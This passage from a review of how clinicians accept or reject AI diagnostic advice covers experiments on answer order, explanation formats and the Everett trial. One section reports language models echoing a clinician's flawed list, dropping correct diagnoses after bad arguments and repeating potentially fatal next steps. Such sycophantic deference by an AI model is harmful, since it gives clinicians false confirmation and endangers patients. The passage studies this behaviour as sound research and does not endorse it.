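Cabitza and Gaube warn mainly about under-reliance, and Qazi about over-reliance. Much of the difference comes from how often the AI was wrong. Qazi and colleagues inserted AI errors into half of one group's cases, so clinicians who over-relied on the AI had many chances to be misled. If an AI is right 80% of the time, following it gives clinicians more chances to correct their own errors than to abandon right answers, at least when they are less accurate than the AI.

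Across the six clinician-first experiments, clinicians missed about 67 of every 100 chances to correct an error and lost about 18 of every 100 right answers that the AI contradicted. If *x* is the share of conflicts in which the AI is right, missed corrections outnumber harmful switches when 67*x* > 18(1 − *x*), or when *x* is above about 0.21. Roughly, then, under-reliance causes more wrong final answers unless the AI is wrong in nearly four out of five conflicts. With the rates from the eardrum photographs, the threshold for *x* would be about one half.

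Counting wrong answers, though, treats harmful switches and missed corrections as equal. One reason to give harmful switches more weight is that they leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never installed the AI, while a doctor who rejects correct advice only loses the benefit the AI could have provided.

### Why clinicians hold on or give way

To learn why clinicians change their decisions, Jussupow and colleagues asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud as they made decisions with both right and wrong advice from an AI. They started from a theory of how people make decisions in practice, in which a physician quickly forms an overall picture of the case and keeps it as long as later findings fit. If findings clash with it, the physician should slow down and reason carefully about whether to keep it. Whether that happens depends on metacognition, the monitoring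 of one's own thinking. A physician who feels confident tends to act and to stop looking for information.

Jussupow and colleagues found that physicians who receive AI advice monitor both their own reasoning and the system. For example, they might ask whether they examined the whole scan, or whether the system tends to misread this kind of image. Wrong diagnoses often followed a lapse in either kind of monitoring. Physicians then based their decisions on beliefs instead of the patient's data, or searched too superficially for more information.

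This helps explain why the same person can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI. A physician who doubts only their own reading risks abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, while one who doubts only the AI will keep errors it could have corrected. When the AI disagrees, the physician has a reason to check both readings, but a physician in a hurry may check neither and go with whichever they already trusted more.

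*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on an experiment with professional radiologists, reports that the radiologists systematically gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated those predictions as independent of their own information. But the same shadow can mislead both a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

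In treatment decisions, clinicians can do more than adopt the AI's recommendation or keep their own plan. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians decide whether to change the fluids and blood-pressure drugs of four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians saw the AI's recommendation for three of the four patients. The researchers had chosen moments when it differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients, so participants were likely to disagree with it.

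Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. They had usually formed a firm view from the patient's data, and they criticised the recommendation without reconsidering that view. Two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, depending on how sure they felt. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the drug but not the fluids, follow the general plan with a different dose, or agree with a treatment but delay it by an hour or two.

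Participants chose exactly what the AI recommended in 42% of decisions when they could see its recommendation and 33% when they could not. Their agreement with senior doctors' usual choice changed more, falling from 63% without the recommendation to 50% with it. Seeing the recommendation had apparently moved some clinicians away from the conventional plan without leading them to adopt the AI's plan in full. With the AI visible, participants departed from the senior doctors' choice in 36 decisions, only six of which fully matched the AI's recommendation. With 24 participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they show why counting accepted and rejected recommendations can miss an AI's influence on treatment. Nobody knows whether the blended plans would have been better for patients than the conventional plan or the AI's.

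Eleven of the clinicians also said they would want more information from the bedside. One explained that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs, do an ultrasound scan and decide from the result. This is a good way to settle a disagreement, but most experiments prevent it by requiring an immediate answer. Clinicians who can order another test may be less likely to adopt the AI's errors or persist in their own.

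### Does experience help?

There is evidence that experience can help clinicians recognise wrong advice, and also that it can make them too sure of themselves to accept correct advice.

In the eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs with wrong AI suggestions fell from 56% to 36% when they saw the AI's answer. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that these doctors "were not misled", because they divide right answers lost by right answers kept and treat any ratio below 1 as a sign that the AI did not mislead. The ratio for this group was 0.9, so the doctors lost nine right answers for every ten they kept.

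Experience did make a difference, however. The table converts the published ratios into shares.

| Clinical experience | Errors corrected when the AI was right | Right answers lost when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 48% | 58% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 50% | 55% |
| 6–10 years (74) | 57% | 52% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 60% | 47% |

More experienced participants corrected more errors and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Students were worse at telling good advice from bad than if they had switched answers at random, while the most experienced doctors were somewhat better than random. The last row is based on 34 doctors and three misleading photographs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the trend is consistent across the groups.

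The X-ray experiment with the poor AI gave a similar result. Students said that its verdict changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, and qualified radiographers said so in 19.3%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. Right advice raised it by similar amounts, 13.0 and 14.7 points. This suggests that qualified staff can change their minds less often without losing the benefit of good advice. The evidence is modest, because Rainey and colleagues gave each participant only three examinations and nearly half used a mobile phone.

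*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a starker contrast in an AI-first experiment, which gave about 20 clinicians written cases of children who might have autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. But the reported figures imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so a couple of different answers would have changed that result considerably.

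Other studies suggest that experts can be unwilling to change their minds when an AI contradicts them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in interpreting X-rays, who would almost never change a decision because of the AI (0.7%). This figure overstates their resistance, because there was often nothing to change. The AI agreed with the group's consensus on 26 of 30 examinations. The researchers also used that consensus as the right answer, so the study cannot show whether the radiographers were right to keep their decisions. The board-certified knee radiologists in the pooled analysis are a better example, because they corrected only about one error in seven. Some of the intensive-care clinicians, particularly the more experienced ones, judged the AI by whether it matched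 what they would have done anyway, a test that rules out learning anything from a contradiction.

Knowledge of the task seems to protect against harmful switches more reliably than it produces helpful ones. A medical degree alone does not give this protection. The physicians in the two drug experiments had practiced for more than ten years on average, yet they made the same mistakes as internet users. The disease was fictitious, so their experience gave them nothing to check the labels against.

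### Confidence and time pressure

The intensive-care study supports the common-sense expectation that confident clinicians will keep their answers and uncertain ones will defer. Clinicians who ignored the AI were often sure of their plan before they considered its recommendation, and one who accepted a recommendation explained that they were "ambivalent about this one". But several of those who kept their plan said the disagreement had made them doubt it.

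In Gaube and colleagues' brain-scan study, by contrast, participants who rejected correct advice tended to be highly uncertain. One possible reason is that the disagreement caused the uncertainty. Participants saw the AI's prediction before they gave their diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, and rejecting the AI's advice may well have made them less sure. Another possibility is that on difficult scans, participants were less certain and also couldn't see the bleeding that would have persuaded them the AI was right. The two studies also measured different things, since the intensive-care cases had no agreed right answer.

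In the eardrum experiment, men were more confident than women but no more accurate without help. The ratios imply that men corrected about 45% of their errors when the AI was right, and women about 55%. Both groups abandoned right answers after wrong advice at the same rate. Men's greater confidence may explain why they corrected fewer errors, but the experiment didn't test confidence itself, so other differences between men and women could be the reason.

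Confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone was wrong to change their answer. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25% while their average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. In the autism study, confidence was high whether the AI was right or wrong. In the first drug experiment, neither physicians' general opinion of AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how often they treated patients.

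There is much less evidence on time pressure. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that clinicians rely on automated advice more when they are under heavy mental load, as in emergency care. That is plausible, since checking advice takes longer than accepting it. But none of these experiments varied how much time participants had and compared how often they switched. Hedman and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per photograph, and Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. Participants followed wrong advice in both studies, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of time.

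Clinical urgency, which often comes with time pressure, may make clinicians less willing to accept advice that contradicts them. In the intensive-care study, they were more willing to accept such advice when the patient was fairly stable, and more likely to fall back on their own plan when the patient was getting worse.

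## Should each side commit to an answer before seeing the other's?

A display that contradicts the clinician works only if the clinician records an answer before seeing the AI's, because otherwise the software has no independent answer to compare with the AI's. But answering first does not guarantee a better decision, because clinicians can anchor on their own initial answer as well as on the AI's.

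Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, found that people's judgments shifted towards the AI's predictions whether or not the AI was accurate, and shifted further under time pressure. But if clinicians answer first, they may anchor on their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) collects several explanations from psychology. People dislike abandoning a decision they have put effort into, and they favour evidence that supports it. They also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the result.

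Design guidance has mostly tried to prevent anchoring on the AI. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding the AI's prediction until the user has entered a preliminary choice, as in a system that shows ophthalmologists its results only after they submit their own assessment. Patients seem to like this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read about imaginary consultations, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor had formed an independent assessment before looking at the AI's. Patients' preference is a good reason to care about the order, but it isn't evidence of which order produces more correct answers.

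### The first experiments on order

Medicine uses the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that slows a decision down and makes people think as they make it, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

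The researchers tried three forcing designs, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

On meals the AI got wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With a forcing design, those rates were 48% and 27%. People without AI were right about 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all meals, participants identified the right ingredient about equally often with and without forcing.

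Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over simply waiting. They also found that people liked and trusted the system less in the conditions where they resisted its errors better. A hospital that chose a display based on staff preference might therefore choose the one that misleads staff most.

Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists each examine X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers before clicking a button to reveal the AI's, and could then revise their own. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%.

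The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings, and the clinician-first radiologists reported 65%. Most of this gap came from non-urgent findings (76% versus 65%). The gap was smaller for critical findings (67% versus 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of what the AI had flagged.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, which Fogliato and colleagues put at 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. In the pooled clinician-first experiments described earlier, clinicians switched in 28% of conflicts. The interface may partly explain why the radiologists made so few revisions. It put a red triangle beside every finding the AI had flagged, including those the radiologist had already reported, so users had to pick out the conflicts from a list of 33 findings. Showing only the conflicts might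 have prompted more revisions.

Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the clinician-first group, while the AI alone reached 94%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-first group was right more often than the clinician-first group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) but less often when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). The study was too small to establish differences of this size. If they are real, showing the AI first gains 2 right answers in every 100 where the AI is right and loses 4 in every 100 where it is wrong, so it would produce more right answers overall whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time.

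Recording a provisional answer took no extra time, but the clinician-first group found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (9% of the time, compared with 22%). These rates varied greatly between individuals. Still, asking a colleague is a sensible response to a disagreement, and a design that discourages it loses some of the benefit of detecting the disagreement.

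### Later experiments disagree about good advice

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a think-aloud experiment by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, physicians who made an initial diagnosis before receiving the AI's advice were the most accurate. Those who received the advice together with the patient's information were less accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. The physicians who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

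A display that contradicts the clinician depends on that last result, which is hard to reconcile with the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise anything. The tasks may explain some of the difference. People are more likely to weigh a contrary opinion when they think aloud about a diagnosis than when they work through 33 yes-or-no findings per image.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) studied 160 trainee teachers rather than clinicians, assigning them either to make their own judgment before seeing AI recommendations or to see the recommendations first. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in twelve classroom scenarios, half with good recommendations and half with misleading ones. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high among those who judged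 first. When it was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group. This difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.13, so judging first may still have led to a fair number of additional wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed difficult endocrinology cases with similar accuracy whether they answered before seeing the AI's output or had it from the start. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases themselves and then reviewed the AI's output, and their leading diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start and were right in 45% to 62%. Contrary to the radiology result, the physicians who answered first made final decisions closer to the AI's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other group. But the study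 had eleven physicians with unequal experience, so differences between them could account for all of these results.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared AI help from the start with AI as a check afterwards. Eight sleep-medicine professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Their counts were more accurate when they used the AI as a check afterwards, but the work took longer, and most preferred to have the AI from the start.

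The evidence that answering first protects people from wrong advice is fairly consistent, though much of it comes from non-clinicians. The evidence is much less consistent on whether answering first also makes people use good advice less.

### The Everett trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) is the most detailed comparison in general medicine. Seventy US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions for working with a clinician.

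The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the system the case, read its diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The 43 doctors in the clinician-first group wrote answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted these into the system along with the case. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently before producing a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Doctors could then question the system and revise their answers.

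Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The scale covered the plausibility of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The average score was 85% in the AI-first group, 82% in the clinician-first group and 75% with conventional resources alone. These percentages measure the quality of the whole answer, not how often doctors made the correct diagnosis.

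Both AI groups scored significantly higher than doctors using conventional resources, but the two orders did not differ significantly overall. The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22), and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16, p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary outcomes in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

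After seeing the AI's answer, doctors in the clinician-first group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lower in 12 and the same in 83. Most of the decreases were a single point.

In the trial, the AI-first doctors read the AI's answer before writing their own, and in the clinician-first group the AI had the doctor's answer when it wrote its analysis. The trial therefore did not test whether each side should commit before seeing the other's answer. Having the doctor's answer may also have made the AI's advice worse in the clinician-first group, which could explain part of the AI-first group's advantage.

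The trial cannot isolate the effect of the synthesis either, because no group used the AI without it. The synthesis was also optional in the AI-first group. The clinician-first group was supposed to see it automatically, but the system failed to show it in 10% of that group's cases. The trial also had no separate group using only conventional resources. The 75% figure comes from the clinician-first group's first answers, so that group's improvement includes anything the doctors would have gained from a second look without AI.

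Everett and colleagues argue that their design, rather than a better model, made the difference. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using an unmodified GPT-4 did not improve significantly, although the AI alone scored about as well as it did in the new trial (medians of 92% and 89.5%, respectively). The argument is reasonable, but the two trials involved different doctors. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The doctors in the new trial also did not outperform the AI alone, so they may simply have become more willing to adopt a strong model's suggestions.

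### Language models that echo the clinician

Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. To check whether it did, they compared 58 of its analyses with doctors' own lists of three diagnoses. The system's analysis included all three diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not received the doctor's list and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap in next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

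A language model's output depends on everything in its input, so the clinician's answer can influence the model's even if the model is instructed to ignore it. If the model's answer moves towards the clinician's, the display will show less of their disagreement. Worse, the clinician may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's input changes a model's answers, using 21 configurations of eight language models and 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model received either the case alone or the case with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps, and was instructed not to mimic the clinician. Each case was run 20 times under each condition. When the clinician's list came from experts, the share of runs in which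 the model had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Some of this agreement was useful, since the models included the right diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often after reading the expert list. But the expert list always contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve its score just by copying it.

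The researchers then removed the right diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Fourteen of the 21 configurations included the right diagnosis significantly less often than when they were given only the case. Across all 21, the rate fell by an average of 5.4 points.

The clinician had missed the diagnosis in every one of these misleading cases, so these are where a contradicting display could do the most good. GPT-5 without extended reasoning named the missed diagnosis 75.5% of the time when it saw only the case, but 65.1% of the time after it read the clinician's flawed list. Seeing the list first therefore removed about one in seven of the useful contradictions that a display could have shown.

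Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when the clinician argued with the model. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The table shows six results alongside the effect of the misleading list.

| Model | Change in how often it included the right diagnosis after a misleading list | Corrected a wrong diagnosis after a good argument | Gave up a right diagnosis after a bad argument |
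|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no extended reasoning | −11.7 points | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, extended reasoning | −3.9 points | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | −10.4 points | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA changed their answers in response to almost any argument, so their agreement gave the clinician no useful information. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, which is a problem because the clinician may have information from the bedside that the model lacks. The misleading list hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of model matters, and results for these models may not hold for newer ones.

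Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure of their reasoning recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in three models. Prompt changes were less reliable against dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the clinician's potentially fatal next steps at least once with the original prompts, and between 37% and 52% with the changed ones.

### Asking the model twice

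A more dependable remedy is to withhold the clinician's answer from the model until the model has answered. For models that give way easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. A contradicting display can do this by making two separate calls to the model, while still hiding the AI's answer from the clinician.

1. The software sends the model the patient's information without the clinician's answer. It also has to leave out anything that gives the answer away, such as a working diagnosis in the notes. Lopez and colleagues ended each published case before the doctors' discussion began for the same reason.
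2. The software stores the model's answer, and no later call can change it.
3. The clinician records an answer without seeing the stored one. This can happen while the first call is running.
4. A second call gives the model both answers and asks it only to list where they agree and differ. It does not ask for a new diagnosis.
5. If the differences meet the rule for showing a display, the clinician sees the stored answer in its original words.

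A language model needs this arrangement, unlike an image model such as the one in German breast screening, which never receives the radiologist's answer. The second call still carries some risk. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can occur whenever a model combines human and machine reasoning, however independent the earlier steps were. The second call might treat a real conflict as a difference in wording, and then no display would appear. Developers could remove the labels that show which answer is the clinician's, and have people check a sample of the cases in which the model reported agreement.

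Neither Everett and colleagues nor Lopez and colleagues tested this complete design with clinicians. Their results support the first call, since the models kept more of their correct diagnoses when they had not seen a misleading answer. The results don't show whether clinicians would then make better use of the disagreements.

The arrangement makes the clinician and the model duplicate each other's work, because the model analyses every patient, including the many for whom no conflict will appear. The second call also adds a charge and a short wait. Everett and colleagues noticed that their system could give different diagnoses for the same case, so a conflict based on one analysis may reflect chance variation in the model's output. Running the first call several times and keeping the diagnoses that recur would reduce this problem, but it would take several times as much computing.

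Having the model answer before it sees the clinician's answer also gives up the improvement that models showed after reading an expert's list of possible diagnoses. This loss matters less because the clinician who wrote such a list had already thought of the right diagnosis.

The larger drawback is likely to be the time it takes the clinician. They have to work out an answer unaided even when the AI could have shortened the task, then reopen the case if the two answers conflict. The veterinary radiologists took no longer this way, but other results are less encouraging. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimated that AI added 78 seconds per case when radiologists consulted it after their own reading and saved 11 seconds when they saw it from the start. Neither change was statistically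 significant. In the Everett trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds in the AI-first group and 688 in the clinician-first group, which was not a significant difference either. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it significant. For a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 92 seconds each would add up to about half an hour.

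## What should the display say besides that it disagrees?

At a minimum, a display that disagrees with the clinician shows the AI's answer. Designers usually add information to help the clinician judge whether this particular answer is a good reason to change their mind. The added information can help only if the clinician can check it against the patient, the scan or their own knowledge. Information that can't be checked may still make the answer more convincing, and if it does, clinicians will abandon correct judgments as well as mistaken ones.

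The common options differ in what they give the clinician to check.

| What the display shows | What the clinician can check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | Whether a second look at the case supports it | How the AI reached it |
| A confidence figure | Whether the AI is usually right at that level, if anyone has measured it | What makes the AI sure or unsure in this case |
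| A highlighted image region | Whether something abnormal is there | Why it points to this disease and not another |
| Similar past cases | Whether this patient resembles them | Whether the patient resembles cases of the other disease more |
| A written explanation | Whether each finding is present and supports the diagnosis | Which findings the text leaves out |
| Evidence for and against each diagnosis | Which diagnosis fits the findings better | What the model never received |
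| An argued case for a rival diagnosis | Whether the clinician's own diagnosis survives the objections | How likely the rival is |

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is the probability the model assigns to its answer. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given 80% confidence are right.

Even then, a contradicting display can mislead, because the cases in which a competent clinician disagrees with the AI are not typical. In the earlier example of 200 cases, the AI was right 85% of the time overall but in only 60% of the conflicts. A display that quoted the 85% would overstate how likely the AI was to be right in a conflict. Confidence figures for individual cases may already be lower when a case is hard, but developers would need to test separately whether those figures are well calibrated in conflicts.

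Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested probability figures on university students. One group solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern, and another answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 60% of the items. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, which is how often students rejected the AI's answer and found the right one when the AI was wrong.

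On the puzzles, students who saw a probability for every option recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any format, although the differences between formats could be due to chance (p = 0.055). On the logic questions, accuracy was no higher with probabilities than with the answer alone (47% against 48.5%). The language model had often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were little help in spotting them.

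Clinicians may not welcome such figures either. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), the 12 clinicians interviewed disliked probabilistic language in every kind of interface they tried. Colours can replace the numbers, but in the primary-care tool discussed later they show how serious a problem is, not how likely the AI is to be right.

### Highlighted regions and similar cases

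Image models often come with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A heat map can direct a radiologist to something they overlooked, and annotations on the scan reduced under-reliance in the brain-haemorrhage study. A heat map helps less when the clinician has already seen the abnormality and disagrees about what it is.

In a 2023 study of 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations such as heat maps did little to undo the harm of biased predictions. Researchers had hoped that heat maps would also expose bad predictions by letting clinicians notice when a model had relied on an irrelevant part of the image. A later chest X-ray study, presented by the radiologist Paul Yi, compared two forms of explanation: highlighting regions of the image and showing similar cases. Physicians were more accurate with highlighted regions when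 the AI was right, but did poorly with either format when it was wrong.

The display can also show similar cases, so that the physician can check the AI's diagnosis by comparison. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that puts the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of it. Like two-factor login, the check has two parts. The software has to retrieve the right kind of image, and the physician has to recognise that the patient's image matches. If the AI has wrongly diagnosed fluid around the lung, the four examples should look unlike the patient's X-ray and so alert the physician to the error.

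The researchers tested the idea on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, who each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four labelled cases | 69% | 27% |

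Solomon and colleagues report an "overall" accuracy of 70% with the labelled cases, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI got right. Averaging the results for X-rays the AI got right and those it got wrong, weighted by how often each occurred, gives about 55% with labelled cases, 52% with either of the other AI formats and 38% without AI. The differences among the AI formats are well within the margin of error.

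The last column is more informative about the theory. Labelled cases should have helped most when the AI was wrong, but physicians did no better with them than with the diagnosis alone. This may be because all four examples showed the AI's diagnosis, so a physician could see some resemblance without learning that the patient looked even more like cases of another disease. A display that contradicts the clinician could show examples of both the clinician's diagnosis and the AI's, which this experiment did not test.

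### Written explanations

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Such text may persuade people to switch to the AI's diagnosis whether or not it is right.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found some support for this worry among 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came either with no explanation or with a heat map, a short text in the style of a radiology report, or both.

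When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were more accurate with text than with a heat map, because they tended to agree with the text anyway. Across all cases, the four formats did not differ significantly.

An AI can describe a shadow accurately and still name the wrong disease as its cause. In the study, three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI if they had read the explanation than if they had seen none. Checking whether the described findings were present would not have protected them, because many of them were.

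Participants liked the text best and heat maps least. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate when it was shown with heat maps than with text, although the same model made all the predictions.

Dermatologists have had better results with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and with a prediction plus an explanation. The journal version reports that adding explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Their eyes also stopped at more points on the image when they disagreed with the AI, a sign of greater mental effort. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reported that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Explanations could do that just by being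 persuasive, so the small gain in accuracy is better evidence that they helped.

### The Columbia study

A larger experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), compared four formats among lay people and physicians. In the lay group, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Every participant saw its prediction and a confidence figure, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model.

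| What lay participants saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, but harmless irregular moles also look like that. A language model had written the explanation to fit a prediction that a separate image model had already made, and it would have done the same for the opposite prediction.

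But the figures don't show that the text made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so they had many more right answers to lose than errors to correct. If they were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, the net effect of the written explanation would be to correct about 44% of their errors and spoil about 30% of their right answers, compared with about 28% and 21% for the confidence figure alone. On this rough estimate, the text increased both helpful and harmful switches, and the helpful ones somewhat more. The AI's errors probably fell on harder photographs, which would shrink the gap between helpful and harmful switches in both formats.

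Text also produced the largest gain in overall accuracy, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the confidence figure alone, because the AI was right on five photographs in six. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would therefore choose the format that most often turned right answers into wrong ones.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence figure and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less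 experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment hardly tested it, because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 photographs. If the physicians were as accurate on those photographs as on the others, all 153 of them together had about 44 right answers that the AI could have led them to change, or 11 for each format.

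A similar problem affects the finding that physicians deferred more when they saw the written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers called physicians deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. About three in four physicians with an accuracy of 11.5% would meet that definition even if they ignored the AI.

Written explanations did seem to help physicians judge how far to trust their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. That could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order another test.

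### When readers can check the reasoning

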